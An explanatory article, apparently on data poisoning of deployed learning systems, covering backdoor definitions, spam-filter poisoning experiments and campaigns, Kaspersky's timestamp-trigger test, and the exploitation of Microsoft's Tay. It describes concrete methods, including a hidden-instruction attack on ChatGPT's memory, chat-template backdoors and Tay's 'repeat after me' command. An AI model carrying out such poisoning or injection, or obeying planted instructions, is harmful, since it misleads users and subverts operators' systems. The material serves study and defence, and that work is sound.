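# Documented poisoning campaigns against deployed learning systems

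## What poisoning is, and what would count as a backdoor

Data poisoning means deliberately placing data where a machine-learning system will learn from it or store it, in order to change how the system behaves later. It is possible because these systems learn their behaviour from examples, rather than following rules written by a programmer as older software did. A spam filter learns from the mail that people mark as junk, a shop's recommender from what customers click, and a chatbot from a huge amount of web text. Anyone who can supply some of those examples has some influence on the result, and a great many people can do so when a system is in public use.

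*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006. The target was software that wrote detection signatures for computer worms. Much of the research since then has been in laboratories, where researchers corrupt a copy of a dataset, train a model on it and measure the damage. Attempts on systems in public use are harder to find, which Vassilev and colleagues attribute to the control over training that an attacker needs. They name three real cases: Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which the company withdrew within a day of its launch in March 2016; Google's Gmail spam filter; and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. The attackers relied on all three systems continuing to learn from the public after release.

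### Where outsiders' data gets in

A trained model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to an input. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed until someone trains the model again. Outsiders can influence a deployed system through its original training set, continuing updates from users, documents it looks up, and what it stores about a particular user.

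The original training set gives attackers their largest opportunity, but also their slowest. Language models begin with pretraining, a first stage on text gathered mostly from the web, in quantities too large for anyone to read. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that training a model with 520 billion parameters efficiently takes 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Many public datasets are only lists of web addresses, so whoever downloads the data gets whatever is at those addresses that day. Researchers from Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and elsewhere looked for addresses whose domain names had lapsed. They found enough domains for sale to poison ten popular datasets, according to *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. Later stages are also at risk, because developers train the model on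 example answers and on people's ratings of its output, and they often recruit large numbers of outsiders to produce both.

In online learning, the operator continually updates the system using data its users produce. A spam filter, for example, has to be updated this way to keep up with new spam. An attacker can send in data, see what happens, and send something different the next day, without waiting for the next model.

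In retrieval, the system fetches documents when a question arrives and gives them to the model to read before it answers. The model's weights stay the same. An answer engine is a chatbot or search summary that composes its answers from retrieved web pages. Operators like retrieval because they can change what the system knows without retraining anything, but anyone who can publish a web page can do the same. Seeding is publishing material so that AI systems will retrieve it or train on it. The same page may be retrieved for an answer this week and used to train a model that appears next year.

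Stored memory is the newest of these openings. Some chatbots keep notes about a user from one conversation to the next. In a February 2024 exercise recorded by MITRE, the blogger behind the security blog Embrace the Red hid instructions in a shared Google document. When a user referred to the document in a chat with ChatGPT, the instructions made ChatGPT save false facts to its stored notes about that user, and the facts were still there in later chats. This kind of attack reaches one person at a time, but everyone who opens the document is exposed.

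### Poisoning, evasion and prompt injection

Vassilev and colleagues first classify attacks by when they happen. Poisoning happens during training, while evasion happens during deployment, when the attacker crafts an input that fools the system without changing what it has learned. The textbook example of evasion is a stop sign altered so that a car's vision system takes it for a speed limit sign. A spammer who misspells a suspicious word to get one message through is also using evasion, but one who sends thousands of messages to change what the filter classifies as junk is poisoning it.

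Prompt injection is specific to language models. A chatbot receives its operator's instructions, the user's question and any retrieved text as a single sequence of text, with no separate channel for commands, so it can follow instructions in text it was only meant to use as material. In direct prompt injection, the user types these instructions. In indirect prompt injection, a third party puts them in a web page, email or document that the model reads while working for someone else. The ChatGPT case above combines prompt injection with poisoning, since the hidden instruction poisoned the chatbot's memory with false information.

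Researchers differ on whether to call it poisoning when an attacker tampers with the documents a model looks up. Many do, and one well-known attack is called PoisonedRAG (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation). Vassilev and colleagues define poisoning as an attack on training. They also use the term "knowledge base poisoning", but classify it as indirect prompt injection because the attacker controls something the model reads and not its training data. Both usages are reasonable. A planted document can affect answers to any later question on its subject, much as poisoned training data can, but the model is unchanged and deleting the document stops the effect.

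NIST's classification awkwardly puts a hidden command to disregard all other sources in the same class as a plain page that states something false. The plain page contains no instructions, and a model repeats it for the same reasons it would repeat a true one. State propaganda and marketing copy can work this way. A workable convention is to call it poisoning when the planted text enters a store that the system keeps, to call it seeding when the text sits on the open web for an answer engine to find, and to say in each case whether the text changed anything the system had learned.

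### What a backdoor is

Poisoning can make a model worse at everything (an availability attack) or wrong about a few inputs that the attacker picked in advance (targeted poisoning). It can also install a backdoor, which is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger.

Write f for a model trained on clean data and g for the same model trained on poisoned data. Let x be any ordinary input, x + t the same input with the trigger t added, and y* the answer the attacker wants. The model g has a backdoor if

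- g(x) = f(x): on ordinary inputs it gives the normal answer;
- g(x + t) = y*: with the trigger added, it gives the attacker's answer, whatever x was;
- f(x + t) = f(x): to a clean model the trigger means nothing.

In practice all three hold only for most inputs, and experimenters report how often. Definitions tend to omit the last condition, but without it a backdoor can't be distinguished from an evasion. In 2019 researchers at the security firm Skylight found a string of text that, when appended to a malicious file, got it past Cylance's AI malware detector. MITRE describes it as a universal bypass. From outside, the string behaved like a trigger, but the weakness had arisen in training without anyone planting it, and Skylight's researchers found it by searching for one.

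How a handful of training images can produce a real backdoor is easiest to see in a toy case. It follows the recipe of BadNets, the 2017 work by Gu and colleagues that Vassilev and colleagues call the first backdoor poisoning attack. Suppose a classifier has to learn to tell cats from dogs from 1,000 photographs, half of each. An attacker takes 20 of the dog pictures, puts a small white square in the corner of each one, and changes its label to "cat". Suppose too that the model gives every picture a score

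s = w·a + v·q

and answers "cat" when s is above zero and "dog" when it is below. Here a is +1 if the animal looks like a cat and −1 if it looks like a dog, q is 1 if the picture has a white square and 0 if it has none, and w and v are the weights that training must find.

The 980 unmarked pictures all have q = 0, so they don't affect v. They push w above zero, so that cats score positive and dogs negative. The 20 marked dogs score v − w, and since they are labelled "cat", training has to make v larger than w. No picture shows a white square beside an animal labelled "dog", so nothing in the data counteracts this, and the model can fit all the training pictures. An unmarked dog still scores −w and is classified as a dog. Any dog with a white square in the corner, including one that wasn't in the training data, scores v − w and is classified as a cat. An operator who tests the model on new,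 unmarked photographs will find nothing wrong with it.

The attack depends on the square. Without it, the attacker has 20 dogs with wrong labels against 480 similar dogs with right ones, and the model learns the majority label. Vassilev and colleagues note that wrong labels alone may have to make up a large share of the data before they degrade a model generally, and that sort of damage shows up in routine accuracy checks. The trigger must also be rare. If clean photographs often had white squares in them, the correctly labelled dogs among them would push v back down. A real network has millions of weights and no ready-made measurement q, so it has to form its own detector for the square, but training pushes it towards the same result.

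Later researchers have used sunglasses and earrings as triggers for face recognition, and have built backdoors without changing the labels, though this takes more poisoned examples. In a language model the trigger can be a word or a phrase, and in one experiment researchers planted such a phrase with as few as 250 documents. The attacker still usually acts twice, first to plant the association and later to present the trigger. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature on predictive systems that need control of both the training data and the input at the time of use.

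A chatbot that repeats a planted falsehood whenever somebody asks about a certain war is harder to classify. Under the definition above, this is targeted poisoning rather than a backdoor, because the model is wrong about a subject and nobody has added a pattern to an otherwise unrelated input. A fair test for a backdoor is whether the pattern still works when somebody attaches it to a question about something else. The literature does not apply this distinction strictly, and Vassilev and colleagues themselves give a "trigger word or phrase" as an example of targeted poisoning.

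### Five questions to ask of a case

The definition can be split into yes-or-no questions about any recorded campaign. For a classic backdoor created by poisoned training data, the answer to every question is yes.

1. Did the weights or other learned parameters change? The "other" covers systems such as simple spam filters, which may keep counts of words and have no neural network. With chatbots the answer is often hard to get from outside, since a model that repeats a planted claim may have learned it or may have looked it up a second earlier.

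2. Is there a trigger? This can be so even where no training took place. Researchers at Pillar Security and Fujitsu hid instructions in the chat template that comes packaged with a downloadable model, a piece of formatting code that arranges the text the model receives. The instructions lay dormant until certain words or contexts came up. MITRE reports that this worked on eighteen models, and the researchers had not altered a single weight.

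3. Did the attacker choose the output? Making a system talk nonsense takes less than making it give one particular answer, and a crowd that provokes a chatbot into saying something vile has usually not picked the words.

4. Did the system behave normally otherwise? If everyone can see that it has broken, it has no hidden behaviour, and the operator will probably switch it off.

5. Did the effect outlast removal of the poison? MITRE notes that behaviour learned from poisoned training data may persist after the data is gone, whereas a retrieved page has to stay available to go on working. Learned effects can fade as well. In federated learning, where many participants' devices train one shared model, Vassilev and colleagues report that most backdoors disappear if the attacker's devices stop taking part regularly. Other backdoors, planted in a model before its release, have survived both further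 training by its users and added safety training.

### How good the evidence is

Evidence about these cases comes from operators, outside testers and the attackers themselves. Operators are normally the best placed to say what changed, because they hold the logs and the weights, but they also have reputations to protect and tend to publish little. Outside testers question the system and count its answers, and others can repeat their work. Their tests are better at establishing how the system behaves than why, and they need a baseline, because a chatbot may have made the same mistake before anyone tried to plant it. The attacker's own claim is the weakest evidence. An attacker knows what he put out and why, but seldom what the system took in, and he may well want to look effective.

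In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware. They traced it to a burst of samples submitted to VirusTotal, a popular virus-sharing platform. The samples all had the same compile time and shared between 74 and 98 per cent of their code. Somebody had used a tool called metame to generate variants of a single file, some of which would not run but still counted as members of the family. The samples are good outside evidence of what was submitted, but the motive has to be inferred from them. Vassilev and colleagues treat the episode as an attempt to cause misclassification, although MITRE lists the actor as unknown and quotes no statement of purpose.

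The catalogue is useful partly because it labels each case study an "incident" or an "exercise". An exercise is a demonstration, usually by security researchers. The July 2026 release contains 18 incidents and 50 exercises, though the division is imperfect because one incident is the work of researchers who found that the face-recognition company Clearview AI had left its source code exposed. Only two of the incidents, Tay and VirusTotal, depended on poisoned training data, and neither description mentions a trigger. The one incident with "backdoor" in its title, SesameOp, was conventional malware that received its commands through an OpenAI service, and nobody had tampered with the model.

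Which cases count as poisoning depends on the definition. MITRE's *Poison Training Data*, a shorter wording of the catalogue's entry on the technique, describes a planted weakness that is later activated by a backdoor trigger. Under that wording, neither Tay nor VirusTotal would qualify as poisoning. The July 2026 text is broader and lists a backdoor as one possible result, along with targeted errors, biased behaviour and general decline. In that release, MITRE rates training-data poisoning as "Realized" and the insertion of a backdoor trigger only as "Demonstrated". The difference may be partly due to how cases are discovered, since an operator sees nothing to report when a backdoor works as intended.

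## Spammers who tried to retrain email filters

A statistical spam filter learns from two collections of mail, one that people have marked as spam and one that they have marked as good. It counts how many messages in each collection contain a given word and turns the counts into a score between 0 and 1. Programmers call such filters Bayesian, after the rule of probability behind the calculation. SpamBayes, a free filter that was popular in the 2000s, starts from this formula, which Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, set out in 2008:

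score = s / (s + g)

Here s is the share of spam messages that contain the word and g is the share of good messages that contain it.

Suppose the word "refinance" appears in 100 of 1,000 spam messages and in 5 of 1,000 good ones. Its score is its rate in spam divided by the sum of its rates in spam and good mail, which is 0.10/0.105, or about 0.95. A spammer then sends 300 more messages containing the word and gets them all reported as good. The word now appears in 305 of 1,300 good messages, a rate of about 0.235, so its score falls to 0.10/0.335, or about 0.30. The filter now treats the word as mild evidence that a message is good. About 106 false reports would have been enough to lower the score to 0.5, where the word isn't evidence either way.

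SpamBayes first moves the scores of rarely seen words towards a neutral value, because two or three sightings are weak evidence. It then takes the words in the message with scores furthest from 0.5, up to 150 of them, and uses a statistical test to combine their scores into one for the whole message. By default, it classifies messages scoring above 0.9 as spam, those scoring up to 0.15 as good, and the rest as "unsure". Leaving aside the adjustment for rare words, a message with two telling words that each score 0.95 gets a score of 0.99. If false reports lower both words to 0.30, the same message scores 0.23 and the filter files it as unsure.

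An attacker can also make a legitimate word look like spam without any false reports. Suppose "invoice" appears in 100 of 1,000 good messages and 5 of 1,000 spam messages, which gives it a spam score of about 0.05. The attacker sends 300 obvious spam messages containing "invoice", and the recipient correctly marks them all as spam. The word's score rises to about 0.70, which makes the filter more likely to flag real invoices.

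### Did "Bayesian poisoning" exist?

In the early 2000s many spammers padded their messages with random innocent words, which people in the trade called Bayesian poisoning. This was mostly evasion, because the filter's word counts didn't change. It became poisoning only if someone then trained the filter on the padded message as spam, which raised the innocent words' spam scores.

*Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) reviewed the published evidence. Graham-Cumming, who worked on the Bayesian filter POPFile, noticed that companies' views on poisoning matched the products they sold. Two companies selling other kinds of filter said poisoning worked, while a company selling a Bayesian filter said it had little effect. Paul Graham, who had popularised Bayesian filtering, argued in 2002 that the words that most strongly suggest an email is legitimate are the names of the recipient's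 friends and terms from the recipient's work, which a spammer can't guess.

The experiments mostly supported Graham's claim about random padding. When Graham-Cumming tried it in 2004, only 0.04 per cent of the padded messages got through. He did better by hiding a remote image in each message to detect when the recipient opened it, but he had to send 10,000 messages to one person to find a small set of words that worked. Blocking remote images stops this attack. Other researchers got spam past SpamBayes by adding as few as 50 common English words, though critics objected that their test messages had hardly any header information, which real filters rely on heavily.

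Only some of this work involved training. In 2004 Henry Stern, Justin Mason and Michael Shepherd added common English words to the spam used to train and test a filter. The share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84 to 67 per cent in one test and from 94 to 84 per cent in another, so the filter was blocking more legitimate mail. A year later Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek found that regular retraining defeated the padding attacks they tried, even when some of the retraining data was poisoned.

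Graham-Cumming added his own attack, based on dilution. Since s is the share of all spam that contains a given word, adding spam without any known spam words lowers s for all of them. In the example above, 300 extra spam messages without "refinance" would lower its score only from 0.95 to 0.94, so the attacker needs a great many. Graham-Cumming sent a filter messages whose whole body was one random eight-letter word, with headers copied from real spam so that the filter would classify them as spam and then train on that classification. After 341,700 of these messages, the detection rate had fallen from 99.80 per cent to just under 97, which let through 101 of 3,417 real spam messages. The filter also became slightly better at recognising good mail. He concluded that Bayesian poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable".

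Evading a filter has remained easier than retraining it. In 2019, according to MITRE, researchers at Silent Break Security built their own copy of Proofpoint's commercial email filter and studied what the copy scored well. They used the results to write messages that got past the real filter, without changing anything it had learned.

### Two attacks on SpamBayes

Nelson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, showed that an attacker could do far more damage with far fewer messages than Graham-Cumming had needed. They imagined an organisation that retrains a single SpamBayes filter on everyone's incoming mail about once a week. They assumed that the attacker could write the body of a message but not choose its headers, and that the organisation would always file his messages as spam. The second assumption rules out the "refinance" attack but leaves the "invoice" one. They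 used a public research collection of 92,189 emails, built around the archive of the energy company Enron.

In their dictionary attack, each message contains a long list of words. One version used an English dictionary of 98,568 words. Another worked better because it used the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet discussion groups, including slang and misspellings. Once the filter trains on such messages as spam, it treats nearly every ordinary word as stronger evidence of spam. The researchers started with 10,000 training messages, half of them spam. Adding 101 attack messages, or 1 per cent, from the Usenet version caused the filter to misclassify 36 per cent of good mail. The spammer benefits when a user who keeps losing good mail switches the filter off and then sees all the spam.

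The figure of 1 per cent understates the size of the attack, as Nelson and colleagues acknowledge. The attack messages are so long that 204 of them contain over six times as many words as all the original mail. Limiting how much the filter learns from any one message would weaken the attack, and so would checking how each message affects the filter. The researchers tried such a check by training small filters with and without each candidate message and counting how many of 50 good messages the filter stopped recognising. The average was at least 6.8 for dictionary messages and never more than 4.4 for ordinary spam, so the check caught every dictionary message and rejected no ordinary spam. Their other defence, adjusting the cut-off scores to the data, kept good mail out of the spam folder but left almost all spam marked "unsure".

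The focused attack targets one message. Suppose a contractor wants to stop a client from reading a rival's bid. He sends the client spam that mentions the rival's name, products and staff, so that the filter associates those words with spam by the time the bid arrives. Nelson and colleagues randomly chose 20 legitimate messages as targets and attacked a filter trained on 5,000 messages. They used 300 attack messages, which is 6 per cent of the original number, although the paper says 16 per cent. When the attacker could guess 30 per cent of the words in the target, the filter changed its classification of 60 per cent of the targets to spam or unsure. With only 100 attack messages and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32 per cent of the time.

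Twenty targets is a small sample, but the formula shows why the attack works. The spam scores of words the attacker guesses rise a lot, while those of words he misses fall only slightly, through dilution. The check that caught every dictionary attack message could not tell focused attack messages from ordinary spam, because they affect a message that has not arrived yet. *Misleading Learners*, a later chapter on the same filter, added an attack that gets spam into the inbox.

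Justin Mason, who had helped run the similar test in 2004, was not alarmed. In *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, Mason (2008) wrote that he hadn't seen spammers use such attacks in the four years since. He suggested limiting how many words the filter learns from each message. This is only one practitioner's impression, but Mason knew what to look for. The economics also fit his observation, because ruining a filter in the hope that its user switches it off is an indirect way to sell a product, and a spammer would have to do it separately for every filter.

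### False votes at the big mail services

Spammers who did attack training used a cruder method, supplying false labels instead of changing the words in their messages. They could do this because a large webmail service protects millions of people with one filter and lets anybody with an account mark a message as "not spam".

*The War Against Spam*, an early account of Gmail's defences by the Google engineers Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, shows why these votes mattered. Google kept a running reputation for each source of mail, such as a sender's domain or internet address, based on automatic classification and on users' clicks of the "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" buttons. The system immediately labelled mail from sources with a very low reputation as spam. User reports also supplied training data for its other rules. But the engineers complained that many people hardly ever look in their spam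 folder, so honest "not spam" reports were scarce, and few would have countered a spammer who submitted thousands of false ones.

The most detailed public description of such a scheme comes from a lawsuit and remains an allegation. In June 2010 Microsoft sued Boris Mizhen, a Connecticut man who had settled an earlier spam case with the company for $2 million. Scarrow (2010), Microsoft's general manager of safety services, wrote in *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams* that the defendants had opened millions of accounts on Hotmail, the company's webmail service, and hired people to mark spam as legitimate by hand. MediaPost's *Microsoft Sues Alleged Spammer For Circumventing Filters* reports that, according to the complaint, the accounts moved up to 200,000 of the defendants' messages a day out of junk folders. Mizhen did not respond to MediaPost's request for comment.

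The effect of the false votes on the filter is less clear. Microsoft's *Fighting Junk Email* confirms that the filter, SmartScreen, learns from user feedback, so the votes may well have shifted it. However, the complaint contains only one concrete success. According to MediaPost, an associate of Mizhen's contacted Microsoft, cited the statistics as proof that people wanted the mail, and persuaded the company to unblock it. If so, the false votes worked at least partly by deceiving Microsoft's staff.

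*Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) provides better evidence that the practice was widespread. It analysed four months of voting records from a large webmail provider, which its summary does not name. Spammers used networks of hijacked computers to control other people's email accounts and vote "not spam" on incoming spam, a practice the researchers called vote gaming. These votes let an internet address keep sending spam for longer before the filter blocked it. By grouping accounts according to their behaviour, the researchers identified 1.1 million that had potentially been hijacked, with a false-positive rate of 0.17 per cent. Because the records came from a working service and the researchers were looking for this attack, the findings make it hard to dismiss the Hotmail case as an isolated one.

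In the best-known case, spammers targeted Gmail. Bursztein, who worked at Google, reported in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly tried to skew the Gmail filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". He counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Google holds the logs, so there is little reason to doubt that the campaigns took place. Bursztein doesn't say how many accounts took part, who ran them or how much extra spam got through, if any. Gmail also combined several classifiers with a reputation system, so a campaign that shifted one part would not necessarily have changed where a message ended up.

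Bursztein recommends three defences against this kind of attack:

- limit how much of the training data any small group of users or internet addresses can supply, for instance by giving less weight to each further report from the same person;
- run a newly trained filter beside the old one on the same mail and see how much has changed;
- keep a fixed set of messages with known answers, which every new filter has to get right before release.

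The limit on each user's influence helps to explain why spammers wanted millions of accounts. A large service's size also protects it. In the "refinance" example, the false reports had to make up nearly a quarter of the good collection, and the same shift in a collection of 100 million good messages would take 30 million reports. A word or sender with no history is much easier to manipulate because it has few earlier counts to outweigh. That would favour attacks on sender reputation, where Ramachandran and colleagues saw the benefit.

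Some companies sell marketers a milder version of this practice. Their "warm-up" services connect many inboxes and have them exchange messages automatically, so that a new sender builds a good reputation before writing to strangers. According to Growbots' *Google Bans Cold Email Warmup*, the messages get marked as important and stay out of the spam folder. GMass ran what it called the most popular such network, with more than 80,000 accounts at any one time, but closed it on 31 January 2023. According to Growbots, Google regarded warm-up as a breach of its anti-spam policies, and Google's *Gmail Program Policies* forbid using multiple accounts to get round filters. A competitor, lemwarm, had switched from Google's API to the older IMAP mail protocol in August 2022 and kept operating after GMass's closure. Warm-up fits the definition of poisoning because its purpose is to give the filter false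 evidence that people want the mail. Claims that it works come only from the companies that sell it.

None of these email campaigns, including those against Gmail, appears among the incidents in MITRE's July 2026 catalogue. An attack that mail providers treat as routine abuse can easily go unrecorded as an attack on AI.

### When a machine supplies the labels

Many security systems train on labels from other software instead of waiting for users to vote. An attacker can exploit this by sending material that the software is bound to label the way he wants.

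The security company Kaspersky tested this kind of attack on its own spam filter. Part of that filter, a neural network called DeepQuarantine, holds back suspicious email while the rest of the filter catches up. It examines technical features such as the order of a message's headers, the name of the mail program and the Message-Id, a code that identifies each message. Its training labels come automatically from the main spam filter. *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?*, published on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, describes a hypothetical attacker who wants a rival firm's email to be quarantined. The attacker would copy the style of the rival's headers, put blatant advertising or known phishing links in the body, and send the messages to Kaspersky's customers. The main filter would label them as spam, and DeepQuarantine would learn to associate headers like the rival's with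 spam.

This kind of poisoning worked once the false messages made up more than 5 per cent of the training data. If the company trains on 100 million messages, that is over 5 million, which its monitoring would probably notice. The researchers then added a trigger. Some mail programs write the date and time into the Message-Id, so the researchers gave the poisoned messages a timestamp matching the day the new model would go into service. This reduced the share needed to 0.1 per cent, or 100,000 messages in the same example. The usual accuracy measures barely changed in either experiment.

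This closely resembles the backdoor defined earlier, except that the attacker doesn't have to present the trigger, because the rival's own mail program stamps the date on every message it sends. When the researchers set the timestamp a year ahead, none of their tests detected the poisoning, including a purpose-built comparison of the old and new models' scores on good mail, which had exposed the other attacks. At higher doses, however, the model relied heavily on the timestamp and began to quarantine mail from other companies whose Message-Id also started with a timestamp.

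In the experiment, the researchers put the poisoned examples directly into the training data, so they showed what the model would learn from them but not whether an outsider could get 100,000 such messages through the company's collection system unnoticed. Securelist mentions the Gmail campaigns as a precedent but reports no attack on DeepQuarantine.

The VirusTotal incident of 2020 may be the same trick carried out by a stranger. Scanners labelled the mutated files as ransomware even when the files could not run, so any company that trained a detector on those samples and labels would have included broken files in its training data. There is no record of whether any company did so or whether its detector got worse. MITRE's entry cites no published report, and AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, repeats the account under the heading "Ingest Poisoning" without adding evidence. Someone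 testing how far they could alter a file before scanners stopped recognising it might have left the same traces.

### How close the cases come to a backdoor

Of the five questions, whether the attack changed what the system had learned is the easiest to answer for the experiments and the hardest for the real campaigns. Researchers could inspect the experimental systems, and they found that SpamBayes's counts and DeepQuarantine's weights had changed. At Gmail and Hotmail, the attackers certainly tried to alter the training data, and sender reputations are most likely to have changed because they respond directly to votes. None of the spammers is known to have planted a trigger. They wanted their ordinary mail to arrive every day, and a secret pattern would not have helped. They did choose the output they wanted, though a filter has only two or three possible outputs. They also needed the service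 to keep working normally for everyone else, because users who abandoned their mailboxes would not read the advertisements.

The focused attack on SpamBayes is harder to classify, though it is targeted poisoning by the definition used earlier. It resembles a backdoor in that it singles out one message, leaves most other mail alone, and lets the attacker decide what happens to the target. But the attacker adds nothing to the target, which somebody else writes and sends in good faith, and the words that get it filtered are there because of its subject.

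SpamBayes scores each word separately, so it can't learn to treat a rival's name as a sign of spam only in bids. Once the name has a high score, it counts against any message that contains it. A person could also push an unrelated letter towards the spam folder by pasting in enough of the poisoned vocabulary. An attacker could build a weak trigger on purpose by sending spam full of nonsense words that nobody else uses. One such word would hardly affect a message with dozens of innocent ones, so he would need to get a string of them into the mail he wanted blocked. If he can already write in somebody else's mail, he has simpler ways to do harm.

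Poison in a counting filter is also unusually easy to remove. The filter computes its scores from simple totals, so an operator who can identify the false messages can subtract them and restore the filter exactly. If nobody finds them, legitimate mail slowly dilutes them. In the "refinance" example, another 3,000 good messages, with the word appearing at its old rate, would bring its score back from 0.30 to only about 0.57, if the word stayed equally common in spam. A neural network such as DeepQuarantine has no totals to subtract from, so its operator would have to retrain it on clean data.

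## Microsoft's Tay, March 2016

Tay was a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter and several messaging apps on 23 March 2016 and took down about 16 hours later, after it had posted a stream of racist and antisemitic messages. Microsoft never published how Tay worked, so nobody outside the company can be sure that it learned from the people who abused it, the way a spam filter learns from the mail people report. MITRE and NIST both list Tay as a case of poisoning, and it would clearly be one if, as the popular account says, internet trolls taught it to be a Nazi.

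Microsoft's research division and the team behind its search engine, Bing, built Tay to imitate a 19-year-old American girl. According to CIO's *Meet Tay, Microsoft's new AI chat bot*, they mined public data and added material from a staff that included improvisational comedians. Snopes' *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (2016) quotes the promise on Tay's web page: "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets".

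### Sixteen hours online

*Microsoft created an AI bot* (2016), an article on the Nigerian technology site TechCabal, puts Tay's first tweet at 1:14 pm. If that is Lagos time, it was 8:14 am on the US East Coast.

Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science, reconstructed much of what happened next from old threads on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). By his reckoning, the first thread about Tay on /pol/, the politics board of the anonymous forum 4chan, began at 11:00. He doesn't give a time zone, but Know Your Meme puts the post at about 2 pm Eastern, so his times are probably Pacific. For nearly six hours, people on /pol/ sent Tay insults and slogans more or less at random, with no sign that they knew how it worked. Then, at about 7:50 pm Eastern, a Twitter user found the phrase "repeat after me" by chance. Five minutes later, somebody posted instructions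 and an example on 4chan. By then Tay had been online for more than eleven and a half hours, and it would stay online for about four and a half more.

Users could get Tay to post a sentence under its own name by sending "repeat after me", waiting for it to agree, and then sending the sentence. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* shows one user trying to get an antisemitic remark out of Tay through ordinary conversation. When Tay declined to comment on such issues, the user got the remark with "repeat after me". Word also spread on 8chan, a forum similar to 4chan. Other users sent in a picture of Hitler to abuse a feature that circled a face in a photograph and put a caption over it.

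These messages came from a verified Microsoft account, and some of them insulted real people. The game developer Zoe Quinn was a frequent target of Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in the games industry. Quinn posted a screenshot of an insult that another user had prompted Tay to send. According to The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft's fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016), some users also made a sustained effort to teach Tay to support Gamergate. It once replied "i think i do" to one of them. Later it answered questions about Gamergate with a couple of nearly identical replies, which condemned the campaign and added that all genders are equal. The Post took this as a sign that Microsoft's staff had intervened manually, while Thomas thought it was a rule written to stop trolls. Either would explain the repetition, and Microsoft hasn't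 said which it was.

Tay signed off just after midnight Eastern with a tweet saying that humans need sleep. The Drum gives the time as 4:20 am GMT, 16 hours and 6 minutes after the first tweet. In that time Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets, about 100 a minute, too many for anyone to check as they went out. Microsoft began deleting the worst of them on the morning of 24 March, but BuzzFeed News' *Racist Twitter Bot Went Awry Due To "Coordinated Effort" By Users* found several still up at 10 am Pacific.

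The company's explanation changed over the next two days. Its first two statements both called Tay a machine learning project. The first began its account of the trouble with the words "As it learns", which suggests that users had changed the bot. The second dropped those words and blamed a "coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". On 25 March Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He wrote that a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" had exploited a vulnerability in Tay, and that Microsoft had made a "critical oversight", but he didn't say what the vulnerability was. He also wrote that AI systems in general "feed off of both positive and negative interactions with people", but he didn't say that Tay had absorbed anything from its users.

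On 30 March, Microsoft switched Tay back on by mistake during testing. Tay posted about smoking cannabis in front of the police, then got stuck in a loop, tweeting that someone was too fast and should take a rest. Each of these tweets mentioned Tay's own account, so it was probably replying to itself. Know Your Meme counts 4,200 tweets in 15 minutes. Microsoft took Tay down again and released a successor called Zo that December.

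### Three ways a user's words could come back

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that the moon is made of paper, and the bot later says so itself. That could happen in three ways. The bot may have followed an instruction to repeat the sentence. It may be drawing on the current conversation, in which case it will say the same thing to that user a minute later but not after the chat ends. Or it may have stored the sentence, so that a stranger who asks about the moon that evening gets the same answer.

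Only the third case is poisoning as defined earlier, because it is the only one in which one person's message changes what the system later does for someone else. A screenshot of the bot's answer looks the same in all three cases, and also if the bot took the sentence from data its makers had collected before launch.

### Repeating on command

Tay's public conversations provide plentiful evidence that it repeated users' words on command. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) found, from a search of Tay's tweets, that many of the nastiest were copies of what a user had just dictated. Davi Ottenheimer, who writes the security blog flyingpenguin, said in *Repeat After Me* (2016) that he had analysed tens of thousands of the tweets and that the cause was "almost always dictation". He added that many people thought otherwise because trolls took screenshots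 of only the last message, which made it look as if Tay had come up with the words.

Ottenheimer published only a small sample, which he describes as non-random, so his "almost always" is hard to check. It also conflicts slightly with his claim elsewhere in the post that any objectionable statement began with "repeat after me", and several well-known ones didn't. But three groups independently examined the threads and found the same thing, and there is no serious doubt that dictation accounts for a large part of the worst material.

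The origin of the command is less clear. Thomas argued that a programmer must have written it as a rule, since a system wouldn't learn an order to repeat something from small talk. He guessed that developers had used it for testing and forgotten to remove it. In *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), a second post on his blog Exploring Possibility Space, he traced it to ALICE, a free chatbot that runs on a long list of hand-written patterns and replies. When he tried the public version of ALICE, it echoed whatever followed the words "repeat this". However, "repeat after me", the phrase that worked on Tay, produced only three dots, and the reply in an older list of rules was a refusal to play word games. His evidence was only that an unrelated bot had a similar command.

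A better clue comes from XiaoIce, a chatbot that Microsoft had launched in China in 2014 and hoped to match with Tay. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (2018) describes 230 separate "skills" that XiaoIce had alongside its general conversation. Programmers wrote most of them by hand, and certain keywords switched some of them on. One skill commented on pictures that users sent in. In its second statement about Tay, Microsoft also used the word "skills", complaining that people had abused Tay's "commenting skills". If Tay had the same structure, "repeat after me" was most likely another skill, a game that somebody had added on purpose, though Microsoft has never confirmed this.

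### Using the current conversation

XiaoIce also had what its designers call a working memory, which was empty at the start of each session and then stored every message and reply so that the program could work out, for instance, which singer a user meant by "him". Tay probably had something similar. It certainly kept some information about individual users. According to CIO, it stored their nickname, gender, favourite food, ZIP code and relationship status in a profile that they could delete.

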